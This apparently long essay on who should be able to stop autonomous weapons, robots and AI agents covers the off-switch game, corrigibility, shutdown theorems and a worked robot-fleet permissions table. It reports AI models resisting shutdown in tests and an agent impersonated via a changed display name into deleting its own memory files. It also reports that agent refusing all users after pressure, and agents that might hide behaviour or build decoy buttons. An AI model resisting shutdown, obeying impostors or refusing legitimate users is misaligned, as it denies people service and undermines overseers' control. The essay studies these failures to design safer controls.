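Russia seems to have chosen a weapon that doesn't need a radio link. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. According to Just Security, the V2U can operate where jamming prevents radio control, and reportedly uses AI to find, select and attack a target without an operator.

If that is right, a jammer gains nothing from blocking the V2U's radio control. But once the drone is on its own, even the Russian soldiers who launched it can't call it off. Any limit on what it attacks must come from what they set before launch and the drone's own software. The description comes from Russia's enemy, and the article doesn't cover how often the V2U really chooses its own targets or whether a timer ends its search.

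It is similarly unclear how autonomously the Turkish Kargu-2 drone has operated. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against retreating forces in Libya with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, which its manufacturer disputes. Observers on the ground can't tell whether a drone has lost contact with its operator or never had one, so investigators of a mistaken attack need the drone's records, which are usually destroyed when it explodes.

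### Weapons that call off their own attack

A weapon that can call off its own attack can do so even when jamming blocks its operator's signals. Its camera may also be the only one close enough to show that a family has walked into the target area. Engineers could go further and build a weapon that refuses an unlawful order before launch, as a soldier must refuse to shoot prisoners.

Directive 3000.09 already requires a limited version of this, since a weapon that exceeds its limits must end the attack or ask its operator. Just Security gives an example of how hard such limits can be to write. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the commander's approval covered only the formation or also allows the drones to hunt for single tanks. A drone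 that called off the attack because it could no longer find the target the commander had chosen would still be respecting that choice.

Suppose a drone's software correctly calls off 80% of the attacks that an operator would have stopped, and wrongly calls off 10% of the others. In the earlier example of 100 jammed attacks, 1 attack that an operator would have stopped would go ahead, compared with 5 if every drone continued. The software would cancel 9 or 10 sound attacks, compared with 95 if every drone returned. Even mediocre software could therefore do better than either fixed setting.

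Those figures depend on the enemy not knowing what makes the drones turn away. An enemy that learns they spare vehicles with a red cross may paint one on an ammunition lorry. That would be a serious violation of the laws of war, but the trick could work on every drone running the same software. The activists who put cones on robotaxis exploited the same weakness. Soldiers are harder to fool all at once because they don't all look for the same sign.

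A weapon's refusal to fire can also kill people. If an air-defence gun holds fire because an incoming missile might be an airliner, the people on the ship it protects may die. Designers of such a weapon can't treat doing nothing as the safe state, and the crew needs a way to overrule a refusal. For an attack drone over a town, a cancelled attack usually does much less harm than a massacre, so it makes sense to let the drone cancel and have the commander send another if cancelling was a mistake.

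Designers should let a weapon narrow its orders but never widen them. It may skip a target, leave an area early or end its mission, but it may not switch to a different kind of target, extend its own time limit or override a genuine order to stop. The commander should know before launch what conditions would make the weapon cancel an attack or mission, so that the plan can allow for them. If the weapon cancels and still has a communications link, it should transmit the reason.

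A weapon that refuses orders based on its own reading of the law is much harder to justify at present. Whether an attack is lawful often depends on its expected military advantage, which a drone's camera can't show. The order may rest on intelligence the drone doesn't have, or it may be a crime the drone can't recognise. A human officer who has to approve the attack can ask about both possibilities.

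### What the Geneva talks decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. On 21 November 2026 they gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an international instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them.

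The experts are working from a draft text that covers deactivation. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner", that the weapons can destroy or disable themselves, or both. Since either is enough, a weapon with no radio link could comply by switching itself off after a set time. The draft doesn't define "timely" or say who should be able to deactivate the weapon, beyond requiring a responsible chain of command.

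A later draft still listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon as part of human control, according to Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Delegations kept revising the text that week, so the final report, which the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September, may be worded differently.

States disagreed most about whether people must be able to intervene after launch. Ireland's proposal would have required humans to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that an air-defence system may have only seconds to meet an incoming threat, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel argued that people can also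 exercise control beforehand, through the weapon's design and the limits they set for a mission.

Norway replied that the proposal didn't demand constant control. If the law requires a commander to reconsider an attack because circumstances have changed, the commander must be able to apply the new decision to the weapon. Pakistan pointed out that a commander may take every care before launch and still be unable to do anything when the weapon goes wrong. This is the strongest argument for a stop in the debate, because it holds even if nobody was careless.

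By the end of the week, the draft had moved towards the sceptics. It now said that people should take account of the circumstances "as feasible", which Sri Lanka feared could excuse unmonitored attacks in intense fighting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots worried that states could treat the measures of control as a list to choose from, according to a later United Nations transcript. Turkey said on the last day that the text should not require constant direct human control, according to that day's United Nations transcript. The following week, Russia told the United Nations' preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that states should choose their own forms of control.

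The experts could satisfy Singapore without giving up Pakistan's point by tying the rule to how long a weapon operates on its own. An interceptor that flies for ten seconds needs a strict limit on what it may hit, because a stop command would arrive too late. A drone that searches a town for an hour gives people time to notice a mistake, so it should have either a link its commander can use to call it off or a timer that ends the search within minutes of losing contact.

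## Machines that judge whose stop command to obey

Cutting the power to a robot arm stops it whatever its software is doing, but an AI agent that takes orders by text message stops only if its software recognises a message as a stop command, identifies the sender and acts on the command. The software's judgement is therefore part of the stop mechanism and can fail like any other part.

Researchers have mostly studied whether such machines would let a person switch them off, and have paid much less attention to which person should be able to.

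### What a machine gains by waiting

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot's goal is to produce as much value as possible for the human, but it has only an estimate of what the human values. It is considering an action whose value to the human may be negative. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

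Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human lets it act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the same average with every negative value replaced by zero, so waiting is never worth less than acting at once or switching off.

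Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of doing 20 worth of damage. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for a human to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the shortcut whenever it would do damage.

This robot allows a stop, even though no rule requires it to, because it is unsure what the shortcut is worth and the human's decision gives it information about that. A robot that was sure the shortcut was worth 10 would gain nothing by waiting for the human to decide. If the human might also switch it off by mistake, it would do better to disable the switch.

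Designers can make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most valuable to its customers when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss in value was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

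### Who holds the switch

The game has only one human, who always hears the robot's proposal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left it to future work to study the effect of adding a second human. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, extends the game to compare a narrow stop channel with a broad one. Its percentages are illustrative.

Suppose a narrow channel reaches the overseer in 60% of cases, and the robot acts on its own estimate in the rest. The channel is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. With a broad channel, someone competent is always available to judge the shortcut, but impostors stop the robot in a share s of cases, whether the shortcut is good or bad. Those cases are worth 0 and the others average 8, so the broad channel is worth 8(1 − s).

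| Arrangement | Average value |
|---|---|
| The robot switches itself off | 0 |
| The robot acts without asking | 4 |
| Narrow channel that reaches the overseer in 60% of cases | 6.4 |
| Broad channel, impostors stop 10% of cases | 7.2 |
| Broad channel, impostors stop 20% of cases | 6.4 |
| Broad channel, impostors stop 30% of cases | 5.6 |

The two channels are equally good when s is 0.2. More generally, if the narrow channel reaches the overseer in a share r of cases, the broad channel is better only when s is below (1 − r)/2. If the control room answers 90% of the time, for example, the narrow channel is better once impostors stop the machine in more than 5% of cases.

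A robot that can't tell impostors from genuine overseers should obey stop commands even when many of them are false. When s is 0.3, impostors tell the robot to stop in 30% of cases. Genuine overseers stop it in a fifth of the remaining 70%, or 14% of all cases, so about two-thirds of stop commands come from impostors. Obeying every command is still worth 5.6, compared with 4 for ignoring every command, because a bad shortcut does twice as much harm as a good one does good.

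Ignoring the channel is better only when s exceeds 0.5. Above that value, a robot designed to maximise value has a reason to disable its own switch. An owner who reduces pranks therefore also makes the robot more likely to obey a real stop.

The more dangerous a machine is, the more prank shutdowns are worth tolerating. If a bad shortcut caused a loss of 60 instead of 20, acting without asking would be worth −4, so the robot should halt when it can't reach its overseer. The narrow channel would then be worth 4.8, and the broad channel would be better as long as impostors stopped the robot in fewer than 40% of cases.

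The calculation overstates the broad channel's value because it assumes that somebody nearby always notices the danger and responds. At Davis station, many people walked past. If bystanders respond only half the time and the robot otherwise acts, the broad channel is worth 6(1 − s). The narrow channel, worth 6.4, is then better even if there are no impostors.

### Overseers who make mistakes

Genuine overseers also make mistakes. If an overseer is wrong in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. When the overseer is wrong more than a third of the time, the robot does better by acting without asking.

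Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They also assume that the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is then σ²R − |μ|C, where R measures roughly how well the human's decisions track the value of the action, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is better when the robot is unsure and the human is competent. As an example of the opposite case, they say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child an off switch.

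In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives many orders from one person and uses them to estimate what that person values. They proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well as a robot that obeys every order. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the first robot does better, but only by sometimes disobeying.

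The robot loses this advantage if its model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots with incomplete models disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

Suppose a delivery robot's software accounts for collisions, speed and battery charge but not wheelchair access. The robot is about to park across a ramp when a wheelchair user tells it to stop. The software detects no problem, so it treats the command as a human error. The people most likely to need to stop the robot may be those whose problems the designers didn't think of.

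Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Obedience is an especially good default for stop commands, because wrongly obeying one usually causes only a delay. But in their setup every order comes from the same person, so the robot never has to decide whom to obey.

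### Corrigible to whom?

A corrigible AI system lets its principals, the people or bodies whose instructions it should follow, correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for such a system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down, even if it modifies itself or creates new systems.

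These conditions protect the programmers but not bystanders. A delivery robot could meet all four and still roll over someone's foot while that person shouted at it to stop.

Soares and colleagues doubt that a machine will accept correction just because it is uncertain about its goal. They imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to steer it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied, and resist anyone who tried to turn it off before it had finished drugging them. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal. This seriously limits the off-switch game, which assumes that the robot already has the right goal and that only its estimate can be wrong.

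Researchers have tried to design a scoring rule that would make a machine accept its shutdown button. The machine scores points for doing its task until somebody presses the button, and for shutting down after that. If shutting down scores too little, the machine gains by keeping people away from the button. If it scores too much, the machine gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the two scores equal removes both incentives, at least in a simple example. But a machine that gains nothing either way also has no reason to check who pressed the button or whether the button still works.

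A machine can also obey a stop command while something it started keeps running. *Human Control* (2023) therefore separates the decision to obey from the result, which counts as a shutdown only if any subagents have shut down too. If an AI agent has started helper programs on other computers, a stop command should shut those down as well.

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose giving an AI system a single overriding goal, "empowering designated human principals to guide, correct, and control" it. They argue that any other goal could give the system a reason to resist shutdown. In an interview with Wilbin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed, so there was no evidence of how well the approach would work.

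Somebody has to designate the machine's principals. If the maker names only itself, only the maker has the authority to stop the machine, however willingly the machine accepts correction. The machine might even treat a bystander's stop command as interference with its maker's control. A designer who wants bystanders to be able to stop the machine has to give them that permission explicitly, but doesn't need to make them principals for any other purpose.

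### When two principals disagree

Even principals with equal authority may give conflicting commands. Suppose that in the shortcut example, two overseers are each independently wrong in 10% of cases. One tells the robot to stop and the other to carry on. If the robot treats both commands as evidence, they cancel out. The robot keeps its original estimate that the shortcut is worth 4, so it carries on despite the stop command.

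Now suppose one overseer is beside the robot and wrong in 5% of cases, and the other is watching remotely and wrong in 20%. If the person beside the robot says stop and the remote overseer says carry on, the chance that the shortcut is harmful rises from 20% to 54%. Taking the shortcut is worth about −6.3, so the robot should stop. The right decision depends on the overseers' error rates, which nobody is likely to have measured.

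A simpler rule is that any authorised stop takes effect, and the principals settle their disagreement before anyone restarts the machine. In the example with equally reliable overseers, they disagree in 18% of cases and stopping gives up an average of 4 each time, so the rule loses an average of 0.72 per proposed shortcut. That loss is reasonable because the robot doesn't have to guess which principal is right while it may be injuring someone.

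*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a real AI agent faced conflicting commands. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that ran around the clock and had their own files, email accounts and access to the chat platform Discord. One agent, Ash, had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of the six, who had no authority over Ash, complained and rejected each remedy as too small until Ash agreed to leave the server.

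Ash then refused to help other users as well. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it had no way to block messages or halt its own processing, so it replied whenever someone new addressed it. After more than an hour, its owner told it to stay, and it agreed immediately.

The owner was right to intervene, because the complainant had been seeing how far guilt could push the agent. But an agent that always lets its owner cancel a stop would also let a careless owner cancel a justified one. An owner who wants to resume should have to go through the normal restart procedure, so that someone can check what the person who stopped the machine had seen. Ash's repeated announcements also show that a machine may declare that it has stopped without having any means of stopping.

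### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks whether an agent can pursue its goals competently and still shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, without trying to prevent or cause a press. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. In them, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it acts as if it does, whether or not it has feelings.

Under the First Theorem's six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and must not regard interfering with the button as bad in itself.

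An agent could escape that result if it didn't care whether anyone pressed the button, but the Second Theorem shows why a useful agent usually will care. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers finding more. Its run may be short or long, and it may find zero to five facts in either case, which makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If its preferences are consistent and it can compare any two outcomes, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the runs, and so has a reason to shorten or lengthen its run.

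Interfering with the button takes time and energy, which might deter the agent. The Third Theorem is that a patient agent will sometimes interfere anyway. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, and expects to be shut down before the next period begins. Thornley shows that it would give up all 50 facts now to prevent the shutdown so that it could find 101 later. A more patient agent would give up more, but an impatient agent is less useful.

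One proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, while preferring better results among runs of the same length. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents chose between run lengths more or less at random and came close to the best possible results for each length.

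Thorstad objects that agents are less useful if they are neutral about how long they run. In one example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press it, whereas a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. For a delivery robot, pressing the button might correspond to recharging the battery to finish a round. Designers would need a way to make the robot recharge without giving it a reason to resist being stopped.

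Thorstad also argues that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, a stop request gives the agent evidence that continuing may be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about human preferences will take that into account. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had trained an agent to be averse enough to interfering with the shutdown button. An agent trained not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, mislead people or build a decoy button.

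How much an agent can learn from a stop request depends on who could have sent it. In the broad-channel example, a stop raises the probability that the shortcut is harmful from 20% to 71% if impostors stop 10% of cases, but only to 45% if they stop 30%. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest when few impostors can use the channel.

Thornley's theorems do not specify who should press the shutdown button. Thornley assumes that all humans want the same things, acknowledges that this is false, and sets the resulting questions aside. An agent that met all three of Thornley's requirements would shut down whether its owner or a thief pressed the button.

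The requirement that a robot not prevent people from pressing its stop button could conflict with security. A robot that rolls away from a vandal's hand is preventing a press, and software that has learned to avoid vandals may also avoid rescuers. It is safer to build the protection into the stop channel, with a cover over the button or a cryptographic check on radio commands, than to rely on the robot's behaviour.

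### A stranger with the owner's name

Ash was also the agent that Perez described as deleting its files and handing control to a stranger. Shapira and colleagues report that the stranger, one of the researchers, first asked it repeatedly for sensitive information about other users. Ash judged the requests suspicious, refused to deal with them further and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The stranger then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed, and refused.

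The stranger opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, so it relied mainly on the name and tone of the messages and accepted the stranger as its owner without further checks. It then deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character description.

It is less clear whether Ash also shut itself down. The case summary says it complied with an order to do so, but a screenshot caption says only that it began preparing a shutdown.

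One successful attack on one agent shows that this can happen but not how often. Ash evidently could check a user ID, since it had done so in the first channel, but it didn't check every time. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but is harder when an agent works across several services. Having ordinary software check the ID before the message reaches the agent would be a stronger safeguard, because a persuasive tone couldn't make the agent skip the check.

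Developers can test for this weakness before they release an agent. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) swaps the names displayed for two AI agents while leaving the underlying models unchanged. A developer could likewise swap the names displayed for a genuine stop holder and a stranger. If the agent then obeys the stranger, its authentication isn't working.

### Keeping the stop outside the machine's judgement

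In another common-cause failure, the fault that makes a machine dangerous can also make it reject a stop command. If a delivery robot's camera doesn't show the foot under its wheel, the software may reject a shouted command to stop as unjustified. Some AI models have also resisted shutdown in tests, although clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated the resistance, according to Thorstad.

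A robot should therefore have a separate, simple controller that receives authorised stop commands and brings the machine to a safe state. The AI software should not be able to change or overrule this controller. Suppose the AI software wrongly rejects one genuine stop command in ten and the controller fails once in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail on only one command in a thousand. This benefit disappears if the AI software has to pass the command to the controller, because a command the software rejects then never reaches the controller.

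Whoever controls the computer a software agent runs on can stop the agent, even though it has no motors to shut off. Ash ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and Ash's owner had administrative control over it. The owner could have shut down that machine without Ash's agreement.

The AI software can still recognise stop requests that the simple controller can't. A stranger who shouts "Stop, there's a child!" has no key or account, and the controller doesn't understand speech. The software could pause the robot for ten seconds and call the control room. A prank would then delay the robot by ten seconds. Designers should let the software add stops in this way, but never let it cancel a stop from an authorised person.

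### Stops that would do harm

The main objection to this arrangement is that some stop commands are obviously harmful. A robot lifting a patient out of bed shouldn't drop the patient because a visitor said "stop", and a delivery robot shouldn't halt on a tram track when a tram is approaching. Briggs and Scheutz argue more generally that robots should sometimes disobey in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*. They imagine a robot looking after an elderly woman who has fallen asleep on a park bench. A prankster orders the robot to fetch a pizza, and it goes, leaving her unattended.

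Their solution is for the robot to check, before it obeys, whether it knows how to carry out the order, whether it is physically able to and whether it can do so now. It also checks whether the speaker's role obliges it to obey, and whether obeying would break an ethical rule or cause needless damage. Checking the speaker's role would have kept the robot beside the sleeping woman, provided it could tell who was entitled to give it orders.

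In a test, a small robot near the edge of a table refused to walk forward because nothing ahead would support it. When a person told it, "I will catch you," the robot walked off the edge. The person did catch it, but the robot had no way to tell whether the promise was honest. A machine that changes its decisions when given reasons can also accept false ones, so an attacker could talk a robot out of stopping just as easily.

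The robot might also talk people out of stopping it. Briggs and Scheutz asked volunteers to order a robot to knock down a tower of cans it appeared to have built. When the robot obeyed without complaint, every volunteer gave the order. When it protested and finally made a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 left the tower standing. The experiment didn't involve an emergency, but similar protests could make people who already hesitate to press a stop button even less likely to press it. A robot designed to object to stop commands should halt first and explain afterwards.

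The risk that a stop will cause harm is a good reason to let a machine influence how it stops, but not to let it decide whether to stop. The lifting robot can lower the patient onto the bed before stopping, and the delivery robot can roll clear of the track. The designer should set time and distance limits for these movements in advance, and the separate controller should enforce them. An air-defence gun facing an incoming missile remains an exception.

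Even rolling clear of a track can be the wrong choice for a robot if someone's foot is under its wheel. Perhaps only a person beside the robot can see the foot, so the maker could let the robot move the last metre or two after a radio stop but make it halt at once when someone presses the button on it.

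## Writing the permissions: a worked example for a robot fleet

A company that runs delivery robots has to turn rules like these into a list of who may do what. Suppose it has 200 robots, each weighing 40 kilograms. They leave a warehouse, cross a yard they share with lorries and continue along public pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second. An AI agent plans their routes. On each shift, five remote operators watch 40 robots each, and a fleet supervisor is in charge.

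The company should write the list before the first delivery. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice about AI agents in May 2026. It said organisations should settle in advance who owns a system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

### A first draft

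| | Pause one robot | Move it aside | Halt the fleet | Restart | Disable for good | Change permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Yes | By hand | No | No | No | No |
| Site worker | Yes | By hand | Yard only | No | No | No |
| Remote operator | Yes | By radio | Yes | One robot | No | No |
| Fleet supervisor | Yes | By radio | Yes | One robot or all | With the maker | Yes |
| Maker | No | No | One software version | No | With the supervisor | No |
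| Emergency services | Yes | By hand | One district | No | No | No |

Each power needs a channel, a check on identity, a time limit and a record.

| Power | Channel | Check on identity | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone pauses one robot | Red button on either side | None | 60 seconds, then it drives on if its sensors detect nobody | Time, position, footage |
| Anyone moves it by hand | Lever that unlocks the wheels | None | Until someone locks them | Distance rolled |
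| Operator or supervisor pauses or moves it | Signed radio command | Personal password | 30 minutes paused, then staff collect it; 20 metres per move | Name, reason, footage |
| Site worker halts the yard | Wired buttons on posts | Entry through the yard gate | Until the supervisor restarts it | Time, which post |
| Operator or supervisor halts the fleet | Wired button in the control room, or signed command | Entry to the room, or password | Until the supervisor restarts it | Name, reason |
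| Emergency services halt a district | Phone call to the control room | Call back to their dispatcher, after the halt | One hour, renewable | Recording, area |
| Maker halts a software version | Alert to the control room | Maker's signature | Takes effect unless the control room refuses within 10 minutes | Fault, version, reply |
| Operator or supervisor restarts one robot | Signed command | Personal password | Command lapses after 60 seconds | What the cameras showed |
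| Supervisor restarts the fleet | Signed command | Personal password | Command lapses after 60 seconds | Reason |
| Supervisor and maker disable a robot | Two signed commands | A separate key for each | Takes effect after 24 hours; either can cancel | Serial number, reasons |
| Supervisor changes permissions | Settings page | Personal password | Takes effect at once | Old and new lists |

The draft also requires all 200 robots to halt automatically if people press the buttons on five of them within ten minutes, in case a software update has made many robots dangerous.

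A stranger can delay one robot for a minute, but only six people on a shift can halt all 200. Permanently disabling a robot requires two organisations and takes a day. Site workers can halt the yard and operators can halt the fleet, but only the supervisor can restart either, which prevents a hasty restart straight after a hasty stop.

### The entries people will argue about

The company may resist giving bystanders a stop button, and European law leaves it room to do so. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is due to apply from January 2027. It requires emergency stops on most machines but exempts the travelling function of mobile ones. An autonomous machine must instead work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both. An enclosure isn't practical on a public pavement, so a delivery robot has to rely on detection.

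ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires a truck to be able to stop within the range at which it detects people, according to ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023 Driverless Industrial Trucks*. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 1.2 metres to stop, and more on a wet slope. Pilz, a safety equipment maker, says the 2023 edition also covers the maximum distance between emergency stop devices. The standard suits robots in the yard better than those on the pavement, and ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) lists it as due for revision.

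Detection can fail, as in the earlier example of a foot under a wheel. Perez would require any physical equipment that an AI agent runs to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without credentials or technical knowledge. The company should fit one even where the law doesn't require it. A thief could use the button and the wheel lever to roll a robot away, but two thieves could already lift a 40-kilogram robot into a van.

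The operators should keep the power to halt the fleet, though the supervisor may want to be the only person who has it. If an hour of one robot's work is worth $15, halting all 200 for 20 minutes costs $1,000. At $1,000 per halt, cost in the earlier model was lowest with five holders and almost the same with six.

The Machinery Regulation makes a fleet halt harder to design. It lets a remote supervisor stop a machine, start it or move it to safety only while the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working. These conditions make sense for starting or moving a machine. Read literally, though, they would also prevent a supervisor from halting 200 robots at once, because nobody can watch them all.

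Another clause offers a way round this by requiring that a machine be unable to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. The fleet button could switch off supervision by cutting the heartbeat signal to every robot. Each robot's own safety controller would then stop it, after letting it finish crossing any road it is on. The company should check this reading with whoever certifies the robots.

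The maker may be the first to learn of a dangerous software fault, but a direct switch would let it, or anyone who broke into its systems, halt every customer's robots. Under the draft, the maker instead alerts the control room, and the robots stop unless the control room refuses within ten minutes. Gulf News reports that OpenAI has a similar rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The draft sets a shorter limit because robots can hurt people in less time than that. If the control room refuses, the record will include who kept the robots running and why.

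As with robotaxis, a false request to halt does less harm than a false request to move. The operator therefore halts the robots in a district as soon as emergency services ask, and calls the dispatcher afterwards to confirm the request. The same caller should not be able to send robots anywhere.

Permanently disabling a robot is useful when someone has stolen it or its design is unsafe, but no emergency requires it, since a pause already removes the danger. The 24-hour wait follows Perez's proposal that irreversible actions require an interval in which an authorised person can intervene.

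### A trapped child

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five countries wrote together, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and how it would affect their operations. The company can do this by testing its draft permissions against imagined incidents.

A four-year-old runs out of a doorway and falls, and a robot rolls onto the child's leg. A passer-by presses the red button and the wheels stop. The child is now lying too low for the sensors to detect, so after 60 seconds the robot drives on.

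The company chose that limit to keep pranks short, but it means a rescuer has to finish before the robot restarts. The Machinery Regulation allows an automatic restart only if it doesn't lead to a hazardous situation, and the robot's sensors can't confirm that it won't here. The robot should stay halted until an operator has looked through its cameras and spoken to the people beside it. The time limit should apply to the operator, who must answer within 30 seconds.

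The passer-by also has to get the robot off the child. Brakes that meet ISO 3691-4 come on when the power fails, which keeps a robot from rolling downhill but also locks its wheels on top of the child's leg. The lever in the draft unlocks the wheels and leaves them unlocked, so on a slope the robot could roll further over the child. A spring-loaded lever, which unlocks them only while someone holds it, prevents this. Lifting handles would help too.

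If someone is caught in the wheels, an operator who tries to help by driving the robot away could make the injury worse. After someone presses the stop button, the controller should block movement commands sent by radio until a person on the spot confirms, or a camera facing the wheels shows, that nobody is caught.

### A prankster and ten robots

A teenager presses the buttons on ten robots in eight minutes. If each robot loses three minutes, the company loses half an hour of robot time, worth $7.50. But the fifth press triggers the automatic rule and halts the whole fleet, which costs about $1,000. The table doesn't allow bystanders to halt the fleet, but the automatic rule lets them do it by pressing the buttons on five robots.

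Five presses should alert the supervisor instead. If the supervisor doesn't respond within two minutes, the robots within a kilometre should halt, because the cause could still be a faulty update. The buttons on that street should keep working, even though disabling them would end the prank, because someone might make a later press to help a trapped child.

Requiring an operator to clear every stop does mean that pranks take up more staff time. Clearing ten robots at two minutes each takes one operator 20 minutes, or four minutes if all five operators help. A robot that has hurt someone will already have halted by then, but the person may still need an ambulance. Operators should therefore answer the most worrying stops first, such as one where a wheel met unexpected resistance.

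### A stolen password

Suppose a thief tricks the supervisor into typing a password on a fake website, then uses it to log in. The thief can halt the fleet, which is expensive but obvious. It would be worse if the thief removed the operators' power to stop robots, then restarted robots that somebody had halted for good reason. The robots would accept every command, because in the draft the company's server signs whatever a logged-in supervisor orders.

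The thief can't disable any robots for good without the maker's key. The company should similarly require two people, each with a physical security key (a small device that proves its holder is present), for fleet restarts and permission changes. It should also delay any change that would take away someone's power to stop a robot by 24 hours, so that person can object.

Any operator should be able to freeze a suspicious login for an hour. A frozen login can't send radio commands, but its owner can still press the wired button in the control room. A thief using a stolen login might freeze the operators' logins in return. That would end supervision and halt the robots, so the worst result is another needless stop. Logins should also expire after each shift. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, lists expiring credentials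 among the controls the NCSC's advice implies.

| Entry | First draft | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander pauses one robot | 60 seconds | Until an operator clears it; the operator answers within 30 seconds |
| Anyone moves it by hand | Wheels stay unlocked | Wheels unlock only while someone holds the lever |
| Operator moves it by radio | At any time | After a button press, only once somebody or a camera confirms that nobody is caught |
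| People press five buttons in ten minutes | The fleet halts | The supervisor gets an alert; nearby robots halt after two minutes without a reply |
| Supervisor restarts the fleet | One password | Supervisor and an operator, each with a security key |
| Supervisor changes permissions | One password, at once | Supervisor and a manager, each with a key; 24 hours before anyone loses the power to stop |
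| Operator freezes a login | Not possible | One hour, with an alert to all staff |

### Stopping the route planner too

When the robots halt, the AI agent that plans their routes is still running. Perez identifies six points where someone could interrupt such an agent: the AI model, the links through which it acts on other systems, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Interrupting the agent at only one of these points is not enough. If the AI company stops the model, the robots can still follow routes they have already received. If the delivery company shuts down its own server, someone can start the program elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the logs.

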